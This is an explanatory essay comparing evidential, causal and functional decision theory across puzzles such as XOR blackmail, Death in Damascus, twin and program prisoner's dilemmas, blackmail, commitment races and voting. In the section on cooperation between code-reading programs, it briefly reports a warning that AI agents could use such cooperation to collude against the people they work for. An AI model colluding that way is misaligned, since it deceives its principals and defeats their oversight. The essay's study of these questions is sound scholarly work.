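Suppose Eve can take either $1 or $100. If she is certain she will take the $1, she can't condition on taking the $100, so she takes the $1. The usual defence is that she should never be that certain, because a stray cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares base a new problem on this defence. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If she learns that a ray has hit her, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If Eve almost always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, so she values that option at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. As with Demski and Garrabrant's agent who always goes left, her fear is accurate only because of her own habit. Carl and Fiona assign the same probability of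 a ray to both options, so they take the $100.

Eve takes the $1 only if she is already almost certain that she will decide on it. If a ray strikes one time in a million, she must start with a probability of less than about nine in a million that she will decide on the $100. So the problem shows that evidential reasoning can preserve a bad habit, but it doesn't show that such reasoning would start one.

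### XOR blackmail

Their other case against Eve doesn't need such extreme beliefs. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an artificial investor worries about a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the later version, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true wants money from her. The predictor sends a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The letter explains all this, and the agent has just received it.

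The sender did not cause the termites and isn't threatening to do anything, which may be why Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* to calling the case blackmail. With an infallible predictor, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

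Let *t* be the probability, before any letter arrives, that there are termites. Someone who would pay loses *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average, and someone who would refuse loses *t* × $1,000,000. Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *t*). If *t* is 0.1, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000.

Eve pays. Having received the letter, she is sure that her house is free of termites if she pays and infested if she refuses, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000.

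Carl refuses because paying can't affect the termites and costs $1,000. Fiona also refuses, but she imagines something different. If she has termites and supposes that her function returns "pay", she concludes that the letter would never have come. Carl concludes that it would have come anyway, which means imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. (Levinstein and Soares have the functional agent reason that she would lose $1,001,000 if she had termites and paid. That is Carl's figure, since in her own hypothetical a payer with termites gets no letter.)

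Fiona's hypothetical is odd too, as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* using a similar case. If her house has termites, she evaluates paying by imagining a situation in which nobody asks her to pay, so she doesn't. He concludes that FDT can't be a theory about what would happen if the agent performed the act. Fiona can accept this, since she supposes only that her function gives a certain output for the input "letter". But then she is asking a different question from Carl's, so she can't claim to answer his better.

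### Why the tickle defence doesn't help

The tickle defence, which lets Eve smoke once she has noticed her craving, relies on the common cause working through beliefs and desires she can sense.

Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defends a modest version of this idea for Newcomb's problem. But in XOR blackmail, the letter links the termites to what Eve actually does. Even if she knows all her beliefs and desires, it is still true that she has no termites if she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she already knows that she will. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, and they agree with Joyce that a theory deserves no credit for a good choice that someone else had to put into the agent's head.

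This answer depends on the predictor being infallible, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a harmless simplification. If the predictor instead forecasts from the agent's character and is occasionally wrong, an Eve who knows she has the character of a refuser can infer from the letter alone that she probably has termites. Paying would then be no evidence against them. An Eve who fully knew her own character would therefore refuse, but one who was unsure of it could still pay.

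### What evidential theorists can reply

An evidential theorist can point out that, among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes people who received no letter.

David Lewis charged that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, would reserve the word "ostrich" for someone who manipulates her beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes her think all is well, which EDT doesn't recommend. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, grant this but think they can show EDT's fault without any exotic predictor.

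In one thought experiment, captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds and sees a red or green light in each. The light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He forgets each round afterwards, and he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

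If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence. In a version where one light is bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice, his probability of torture falls to about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying. But paying has no effect on the coin, and the captors torture payers just as often as non-payers, so Carl and Fiona would both keep the dollar.

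The best evidential reply to both cases is to choose a policy before the evidence arrives. Before the agent gets a letter, her policy on paying is not evidence about termites. She conditions on each policy, gets the two averages above, and refuses. John's policy is likewise not evidence about the coin, so an evidential agent who chose in advance would not pay either.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calls this view updateless EDT and describes it as "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". Updateless EDT also takes one box when both boxes are transparent. Its practical advantage is that the agent needs only correlations, which she can estimate by watching people with different policies, and not the logical arrows, which nobody knows how to discover.

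The two still differ when a policy is correlated with something it doesn't influence. Suppose anxious homeowners have their houses inspected more often and are also more willing to pay when such a letter comes, so that 10% of payers have termites and 11% of refusers do. An updateless evidential agent who relies on these figures expects to lose $100,900 if her policy is to pay and $110,000 if it is to refuse, so she pays. Fiona keeps the probability of termites the same in both hypotheticals and refuses.

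The evidential theorist will answer that the agent presumably knows whether she has had her house inspected. Given that knowledge, her policy gives her no further evidence about termites, so she refuses too. This is the tickle defence again, and it works here. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT and FDT differ only in problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers suspect are not well defined. If so, the choice between them depends mostly on whether it is easier for an agent to know herself well enough to remove misleading correlations, as updateless EDT requires, or to have the right graph, as FDT requires.

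MacDermott and colleagues also consider a functional agent who updates on what she sees, and they expect her to disagree with Eve about XOR blackmail. Even after reading the letter, the functional agent holds the termites fixed when she supposes a different output, so she refuses to pay. Eve has to choose a policy to reach the same answer.

### Death in Damascus

The case against causal decision theory begins with a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular among philosophers. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where he finds that Death had an appointment with him. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city she would be in and wrote it down. His predictions are perfect, and he can't change what he wrote. The agent values her life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1.

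Let *s* be Carl's probability that he will stay. Since Death will be wherever Carl is, *s* is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. But he treats Death's location as fixed while he compares his options, so staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *s*) to him and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *s* − $1. If he is 90% sure that he will stay, he values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. He therefore leans towards fleeing, which then starts to look worse. As in Murder Lesion, Joyce's account has him settle where the two options are equal:

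1,000 × (1 − *s*) = 1,000 × *s* − 1, so *s* = 0.5005

He is then 50.05% sure that he will stay in Damascus and 49.95% sure that he will flee. If he chooses at random with those probabilities, then nearly half the time he pays $1 to flee to Aleppo and dies there. Fiona considers each possible output of her decision procedure and finds that Death would be waiting in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. Eve does the same.

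Causal theorists can answer that Joyce permits any act at this point, including staying, and that Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what the agent should believe. The loss is also small, about 50 cents on average. Causal theorists regard the wavering as a fair response to a situation in which, whatever the agent does, she would have lived if she had done the other thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject that last claim, because if she had gone elsewhere, Death would have written down another city. Ordinary usage supports Carl here. Schwarz argues that when a box turns out to be empty, the natural reading of "if you had taken it" leaves the contents as they are. He allows that another reading becomes available when the predictor is very reliable, and Death is as reliable as a predictor can be.

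### The random coin

In 2014, Ahmed published a case that is harder for causal theorists. *Dicing with death*, a post on his paper, describes an agent who can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where she goes. Death can't predict how the coin will land. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the coin costs $1, fleeing is now free, and Death can foresee whether she buys the coin.

Let *d* be Carl's probability that Death is in Damascus. He values staying at $1,000 × (1 − *d*) and fleeing at $1,000 × *d*, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin gives him an even chance of avoiding Death in either city, so using it is worth $500 − $1 = $499, and he turns it down and dies. For Fiona and Eve, going to either city without the coin means certain death and is worth nothing, so they pay $1 for an even chance of living.

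In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends causal theory against this case and observes that the case, like many alleged counterexamples, relies on an adversary with fantastic predictive power. Carl can say that the coin only sends him to a city he could have gone to for free. But he also knows that everyone who goes without the coin dies and that half of those who buy it live.

This is the most intuitively compelling of the cases against Carl, and Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would actually refuse the coin. They leave open whether another version of causal theory could recommend buying it.

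### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares therefore add a case that doesn't depend on how a causal agent deliberates. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is again worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. After the fee, climbing is worth $500 if she dies there and −$1 if she survives.

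| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Carl does better in either city than on the mountain, wherever Death is. Climbing is therefore causally dominated, and every standard version of causal theory rules it out. He goes to one of the cities, dies, and gets nothing. Fiona considers only the outcomes on the diagonal, where Death has predicted her correctly. These are worth $0, $0 and $500, so she climbs. Eve also climbs, because climbing is evidence that Death will be on the mountain.

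The causal theorist can give the same answer as in Newcomb's problem. If we leave out Aleppo, staying in Damascus corresponds to taking both boxes, and climbing corresponds to taking one. Staying and taking both boxes are better whatever the predictor has done, while climbing and taking one box go with a better prediction. Someone who takes both boxes can therefore refuse to climb for the same reason. Levinstein and Soares turned to cases like these hoping for more agreement than Newcomb's problem produces, but this one seems likely to divide people in the same way.

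### Whether dominance is a neutral test

Carl can still ask how it could be rational to choose an act that is worse in every column of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that comparing acts within a column already assumes his theory, because it changes the agent's act while holding the prediction of that act fixed. They compare this to imagining that a calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

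Some proponents of functional decision theory propose a functional notion of dominance in place of the causal one. One act dominates another if, with all subjunctive dependencies held constant, switching the function's output to it is sometimes better and never worse. They also describe an evidential notion, on which the act with the higher conditional expected utility dominates. Since each theory has its own notion, they conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories, and they prefer to compare how much utility agents tend to achieve.

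Evidential and causal decision theory already disagree about when a dominance argument is sound. In the terms of *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, evidential theory requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theory requires them to be causally independent. Functional decision theory instead requires that the states not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. A causal decision theorist therefore can't cite dominance against functional decision theory without first defending causal independence as the right requirement.

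The three notions of dominance are less alike than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Their evidential version just compares expected utilities, whereas dominance is supposed to hold in every state, whatever the probabilities. Their functional version does compare cases, but neither act dominates in the standard Newcomb problem, because one-boxing is better by $999,000 if the predictor is right and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 if she is wrong. Fiona, the functional decision theorist, therefore has to use the predictor's 99% accuracy to choose. Carl's causal argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on probabilities, which is part of its appeal.

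The three theories can also agree on a dominance argument when the kinds of independence coincide. In XOR blackmail, before the letter arrives, whether the agent has termites is independent of her policy in all three senses. A policy of refusing costs the same as a policy of paying if she has termites and $1,000 less if she doesn't, so all three theories favour a policy of refusing.

Average utility isn't a neutral replacement either, because payers do better among people who receive the letter but worse among homeowners in general. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases.

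### The verdicts side by side

| Problem | Evidential theory | Causal theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Smoking lesion | Refrains | Smokes | Smokes |
| Cosmic ray problem | $1 if nearly certain of taking it | $100 | $100 |
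| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| John and the red light | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Death in Damascus | Stays | Wavers, on Joyce's account | Stays |
| Random coin | Buys it | Declines it | Buys it |
| Death on Olympus | Climbs | Goes to a city | Climbs |

Because Eve and Fiona agree in Newcomb's problem and in all three encounters with Death, some readers take FDT to be evidential theory under another name. The table rules this out, and the formulas show where the difference lies. Isaacs and Levinstein divide the facts into those downstream of a choice and those that are not. Let *K* stand for the facts that are not downstream, and let V(*a*, *K*) be the average utility of act *a* given those facts. Then

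EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K* | *a*) × V(*a*, *K*)

CDT and FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × V(*a*, *K*)

Eve revises her probabilities for *K* in light of her act. Carl and Fiona don't, but they disagree about what belongs in *K*. Carl puts in everything his physical act doesn't cause, including the prediction. Fiona leaves the prediction out because it depends on her function's output, but she keeps the termites, the lesion and John's coin.

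## Games against copies, causal agents and blackmailers

In a game, Fiona has to decide whether to hold the other player's move fixed. She may therefore choose differently against different opponents even when the payoffs are the same.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's winnings are as follows, and the twin faces the same payoffs:

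| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Carl defects because defecting earns him $1,000 more whatever his twin does. His twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. Fiona considers both possible outputs of the function she shares with her twin. If it returns "cooperate", she gets $1,000,000, and if it returns "defect", she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. Eve also cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too.

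These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the prediction, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. If the twin's move matches Fiona's with probability *m*, whichever output she supposes, cooperating is better when *m* is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

The threshold is this low only because mutual cooperation is worth so much more than the extra $1,000. Topper uses a game in which mutual cooperation pays 7, mutual defection pays 4, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Cooperating is then worth 7*m* + (1 − *m*) and defecting is worth 4*m* + 10(1 − *m*), so cooperating is better only if *m* is above 0.75. Against an approximate copy that matches Fiona's move 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2, so she cooperates.

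Often making the same move as an opponent is not enough reason to cooperate. Two strangers who each cooperate 90% of the time out of habit will make the same move in 82% of their games, but neither would have moved differently if the other had. Fiona defects against such a stranger.

### Other opponents

Someone who knows only the twin case might expect FDT agents to cooperate with everybody. With the same payoffs, Fiona's calculations for four opponents are:

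| Opponent | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Fiona's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact twin | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperates |
| An approximate copy that matches her 80% of the time | $800,000 | $201,000 | Cooperates |
| Carl, who defects whatever she does | $0 | $1,000 | Defects |
| Someone who always cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Defects |

Fiona defects against the unconditional cooperator because nothing she does changes that player's move. If she cares about the other player's welfare, her utilities should already include it, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

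Another follower of FDT may also be a bad partner if her goals differ. Suppose Fiona's opponent wants only to finish with more money than Fiona. If both make the same move, they tie, so the opponent has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Her decision problem is different from Fiona's, and Fiona has no reason to expect their choices to vary together.

The case is harder when Fiona wants the money for a hospital and her opponent wants it for an opera house. Each wants to maximize her own winnings, so their problems have the same form. But an agent's goals are part of the model P, so the 2017 paper's notation represents the two players' outputs as separate variables. Fiona cooperates if her graph treats only the pattern of payoffs as relevant and makes both moves depend on one function, but she defects if the graph keeps the two outputs separate. The published theory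 has no rule for choosing between these graphs.

### Cooperation by proof

Players can also make their moves depend on each other by reading each other's code. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no defector can exploit them. But the program defects against a copy that contains one extra comment. Simulating the opponent seems more flexible, but if both programs do it, each waits for its simulation of the other, so neither finishes.

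*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates", and let □ again mean "it is provable that".

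1. FairBot 1 cooperates if it can prove B, and FairBot 2 cooperates if it can prove A. Anyone can read this off the code, so arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By steps 1 and 2, arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble with the $5 and $10 bills, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
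5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose two programs cooperate by default and defect only if they can prove that the other will defect. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect.

Unlike the programs that compare code, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages. They can also use different axioms, provided that both sets include a common core strong enough for the argument. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something worse, but it won't, and nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by spreading it.

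The alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. Showing that FairBot defects against a defector requires ruling out a proof that the defector cooperates, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't rule out such false proofs by itself.

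No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes that program's particular code. The results also assume that programs can exchange code with perfect reliability and run computations that may be enormous. Barasz and colleagues claim to have shown only that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

Later work has reduced the computing problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. He reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider this version without hints, and all of them at first wrongly expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. Programs with different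 code also cooperate if each does so on finding a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, with a length limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code.

Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that no one yet knows how large *k* must be. Finding an explicit figure would first require checking a condition of Critch's theorem for a particular proof system. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have verified proof-based cooperation in the proof assistant Lean 4, with software that writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

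Another approach makes simulation workable by having each program skip it a small fraction of the time and act directly. If each program skips simulation 1% of the time and cooperates when it does so, a chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average. Each program in the chain can then copy the cooperation of the one it simulated. Levine notes that supporters consider this approach more robust than searching for proofs. He also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could use the approach to collude against the people they work for.

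FairBot is a useful opponent for testing the theories, though it doesn't follow FDT itself, since it applies a fixed rule and never compares expected payoffs. Suppose FairBot can analyse Fiona's code. If her function returned "defect", no sound proof of her cooperation could exist, so FairBot would defect and she would get $1,000. If her function returns "cooperate" and FairBot can prove it, she gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates. Carl treats FairBot's move as fixed by the time he chooses, so he defects and gets $1,000. If he could submit a program beforehand, however, he would submit FairBot, because the code he submits causes his opponent's response.

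### Mechanical blackmail

Predictors can also use what they know about an agent to threaten her. In XOR blackmail, paying had no effect on the termites, so Carl refused along with Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a case from Soares and Fallenstein in which paying does prevent the damage. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running. She perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay, and runs the program only if the agent would. The agent has just received a letter from the program notifying her of the threat.

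Carl and Eve pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so they are safe targets, and both would have bought a binding commitment to refuse if someone had offered it in time. Fiona's graph runs as follows:

Output for "letter" → Forecast → Program runs → Letter

If her function returns "pay", the program runs and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the program never starts and she loses nothing, so she refuses even after receiving the letter. A timeless agent also refuses, because the letter depends on her output and she recomputes it.

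Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. Refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000 if every payer receives a letter. Fiona therefore refuses when *e* is below 0.1%. At the 0.09% that Yudkowsky and Soares use, refusing costs $900. They also write that she pays at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.

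Fiona's defence against blackmail requires a much more accurate predictor than her one-boxing, which needs one only slightly better than chance. A blackmailer who wrongly threatens even 1% of refusers can collect from her, because each mistake costs a refuser a thousand times the payment. If the blackmailer also overlooks half of the payers, paying costs only $500 on average, and the error rate above which she pays falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

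Publication costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 too. If she thinks a target will pay with probability *p*, running the program is worthwhile only when *p* × $1,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, so she has to be more than 99.9% sure that the target will pay.

### Opponents who commit first

Fiona's refusal protects her only because the blackmailer acts on a forecast of her response. Suppose a different blackmailer has committed to running the program against everyone. Fiona's decision now has no effect on whether she receives a letter, so she pays.

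But Fiona should also ask why the blackmailer bound herself. If the blackmailer did so after working out that Fiona would pay, the commitment depends on Fiona's decision function, and refusing could have prevented it. If the blackmailer would have bound herself anyway, Fiona can only limit the damage. FDT gives an answer in both cases, but Fiona may be unable to tell which case she is in.

The same difficulty arises when two players who can both predict and commit have to split $100. Suppose each asks for either $30 or $70. They share the remainder equally if both ask for $30, and get nothing if both ask for $70. Fiona's payoff comes first in each cell.

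| | Other player asks for $30 | Other player asks for $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona asks for $30 | $50, $50 | $30, $70 |
| Fiona asks for $70 | $70, $30 | $0, $0 |

Exact copies have no trouble here, since both ask for $30 and end up with $50. But if one player can visibly bind herself to asking for $70, the other can do no better than accept $30. Each player therefore wants to commit first, which creates a commitment race. If both commit without checking on each other, they get nothing.

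Prediction makes the race to commit harder to judge, because a player can win it without acting first. If she is going to insist on $70 whatever the other player does, a good predictor will adapt to that in advance. To win, a player must then settle on a demand without considering the opponent's, which means committing while she still knows very little. Topper counts "costless commitment" as an advantage of FDT, meaning that against an accurate predictor, its followers already choose as they would have wanted to bind themselves. When both players have this ability, they risk making incompatible demands.

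Refusing to yield can be a good policy. Suppose the other player commits to asking for $70 only if she expects Fiona to yield, and otherwise asks for $30. If Fiona would yield, she gets $30. If she would refuse to yield to a committed opponent but otherwise ask for $30, she gets $50 when the opponent predicts her correctly and nothing when the prediction is wrong. Refusing is better if the opponent's error rate is below 40%. But if the other player has adopted the same policy and each wrongly expects the other to yield, both commit and both get nothing.

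Fiona could soften her policy by sometimes yielding to a demand for $70. If she yields with a probability just below five sevenths, the other player expects slightly less than $50 from the demand, so she gains nothing by making it. A clash is then no longer certain, but the policy works only if both players accept $50 as the fair share. If the other player thinks she deserves $70, she may regard Fiona's resistance as the unfair demand.

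Research on programs that read each other's code has not produced a general solution. Barasz and colleagues note that their methods turn other games into bargaining problems but do not solve those problems. They expect an even harder problem when three programs must divide a prize by majority agreement.

Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) proposes a solution for games whose players predict each other perfectly. The procedure repeatedly discards any outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself, until at most one is left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first discards the two outcomes where only one player defects. Cooperating then guarantees more than defecting, so only mutual cooperation survives.

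In the $100 game, the procedure first discards the outcome where both get nothing, since asking for $30 guarantees at least $30. In the outcomes that remain, anyone who asks for $70 gets it, so each player can count on $70. No outcome gives both of them that much, so the procedure discards the rest too. Fourny acknowledges that his solution doesn't always exist, and here there is none because each player expects the other to yield.

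People who send agents to bargain for them may be able to limit the damage without solving the bargaining problem. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on changing the agents' available actions and incentives so that, however the agents play, none of the people they represent does worse.

### An evolutionary model

Topper tested how FDT agents would fare in a mixed population. He simulated 10,000 players of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1, divided equally between FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stood for causal agents. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Players met in 100 random pairings per generation. Then 1% of them reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% changed type at random. High earners were more likely to reproduce, and low earners were more likely to die.

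The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and otherwise defected. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. FDT usually came to dominate the population, including in six runs with random payoffs. FDT agents always defected and did no better than causal agents when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, but they began to win when it was right about 65% of the time.

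They also overcame a large initial majority of defectors, but only with mutation. Without it, the defectors continued to outnumber them about nine to one. This is odd because, by the paper's formulas, cooperating on a 90% reliable signal should already give a higher payoff than defecting when one player in ten follows FDT. The program may have used a stricter rule than the text describes.

The model shows that recognizing and cooperating with one's own kind can spread. However, a simple program that cooperates whenever the signal indicates FDT would have done just as well without any theory of choice. The model also doesn't let agents fake the signal. In a population of only FDT agents, each averages 6.7 per game, but a defector who gave off their signal would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 until the others learned to distrust the signal. Topper points out that his FDT agents defect when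 the signal is wrong, even when they know that everyone in the population follows FDT.

He ran two other simulations. In one, a transparent Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT took over quickly even when every agent started out causal. In the other, with random payoffs and accuracies, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. This follows from the payoffs, since one-boxers earn more whenever the predictor is accurate enough.

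In the other simulation, players picked a number from 0 to 100 and tried to guess two thirds of the average. A third of them guessed at random, a third were causal agents and a third followed FDT. The FDT agents guessed 21.05, exactly on target, while the causal agents guessed 23.68. But Topper had programmed the causal agents to ignore one another, a simplification he acknowledges and one that causal theory doesn't require. In a population of 10,000, one player's guess barely affects the average, so a causal agent who could predict the other causal agents would aim for the same number as the FDT agents. Both groups would then guess 20, and FDT would have no advantage.

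## Voting and collective action

In Topper's guessing game, one player's number barely changed the average of 10,000 guesses. One ballot also has little effect in most elections, and voting takes time, so a causal decision theorist may see no reason to vote. A functional decision theorist may have a reason to vote if enough other people's decisions depend on the same function as hers.

### Ten voters

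Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth. Nine other agents face the same choice, and she receives $1,000,000 only if all ten independently choose to vote.

Let *p* be Carl's probability that all nine of the others vote. His vote doesn't affect theirs, so voting is worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000 and staying at home is worth nothing, so he votes if *p* is above 0.1%. But if ten causal agents know how one another reason and each expects the others to stay at home, all ten do so and get nothing.

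Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the problem when they say that none of these causal agents will vote unless they are already convinced that the other nine will. Carl will vote if he thinks the chance that all nine others will vote is above 0.1%. If he thinks that each of them will vote with probability *r*, independently of the rest, he needs *r*⁹ to be above 0.001, so *r* must be above about 46%. Ten causal agents who expect one another to vote will therefore all vote. But everyone voting and no one voting are both stable outcomes, and nothing in CDT steers the group towards the better one.

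Fiona considers the two outputs of the function that all ten agents share. If it returns "vote", everyone votes and she gains $999,000. If it returns "stay at home", she gets nothing. She therefore votes, even if she cares nothing about the other nine. Voting can still be worthwhile if the others are imperfect copies of her. If each independently votes with probability 0.9 when her output is "vote", all nine vote with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and her expected gain from voting is about $386,400. But if she knows that one of them will stay at home whatever she does, she stays at home too.

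### The same agent on different days

The other parties can also be the agent's own later selves. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and takes a few dozen gym visits. She hates exercise, so skipping a visit is worth $1,000 to her.

Suppose an agent needs 40 visits. Going every time gains the agent $1,000,000 and costs the $40,000 that skipping every visit would have brought. Carl would like to have gone 40 times, but going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make him go in the future. He skips today and reasons the same way next week. (If each visit made the next one easier, he could count that as an ordinary effect of going.) Fiona reasons that if nothing relevant changes between this week and next, her decision function will return the same output both times. She therefore compares going regularly with skipping regularly, and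 she goes.

Most weeks differ in some way. If Fiona has the flu, she can stay home without supposing that she would also stay home when well, because her function receives a different input. But she could find an excuse on almost any day, such as rain or a long meeting, and if her function returns "skip" for every excuse, she never gets fit. A year of missed visits would also be evidence that her reasoning doesn't control whether she goes.

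### One vote and a bloc of votes

Ordinary elections involve many more people, most of them strangers with different goals. In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky imagines a regional election where Kodos beat Kang last time by 50,833 votes to 50,220. A voter would need an hour to research the candidates and another to drive to the polling place. Kang lost by 613 votes, so one more vote for him would not have changed the result, but 614 more would have elected him.

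Yudkowsky asks where election results come from if nobody bears responsibility for an election with a margin of three votes. A causal theorist can answer that the voters caused the result together, though none could have changed it alone, but she still has only one ballot to cast. Fiona's position is different if she is one of *m* people who will all vote for Kang when her function returns "vote" and all stay at home otherwise.

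Suppose that two hours of Fiona's time are worth $40 and that Kang's victory is worth $1,000 to her. She doesn't know how everyone outside the bloc will vote. She thinks their votes are equally likely to leave Kang with any lead from −5,000 to 4,999, which makes 10,000 possibilities, and a tie goes to Kodos. A single extra vote elects Kang in only one of these cases, the tie. A bloc of *m* voters elects him in *m* cases, as long as *m* is no more than 5,001. Her expected gain from the output "vote" is therefore

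(*m* / 10,000) × $1,000 − $40 = $0.10 × *m* − $40

| Size of the bloc | Chance that it decides the election | Fiona's expected benefit | After her $40 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | $0.10 | −$39.90 |
| 100 | 1% | $10 | −$30 |
| 400 | 4% | $40 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | $100 | $60 |

Carl treats every other vote as fixed, so he is always in the first row. Fiona should vote if *m* is above 400. If Kang's victory were worth only $100 to her, she would need a bloc of more than 4,000. Yudkowsky likewise says voting can still be irrational if the election won't be close, the candidates are too similar or the pool of similar voters is too small.

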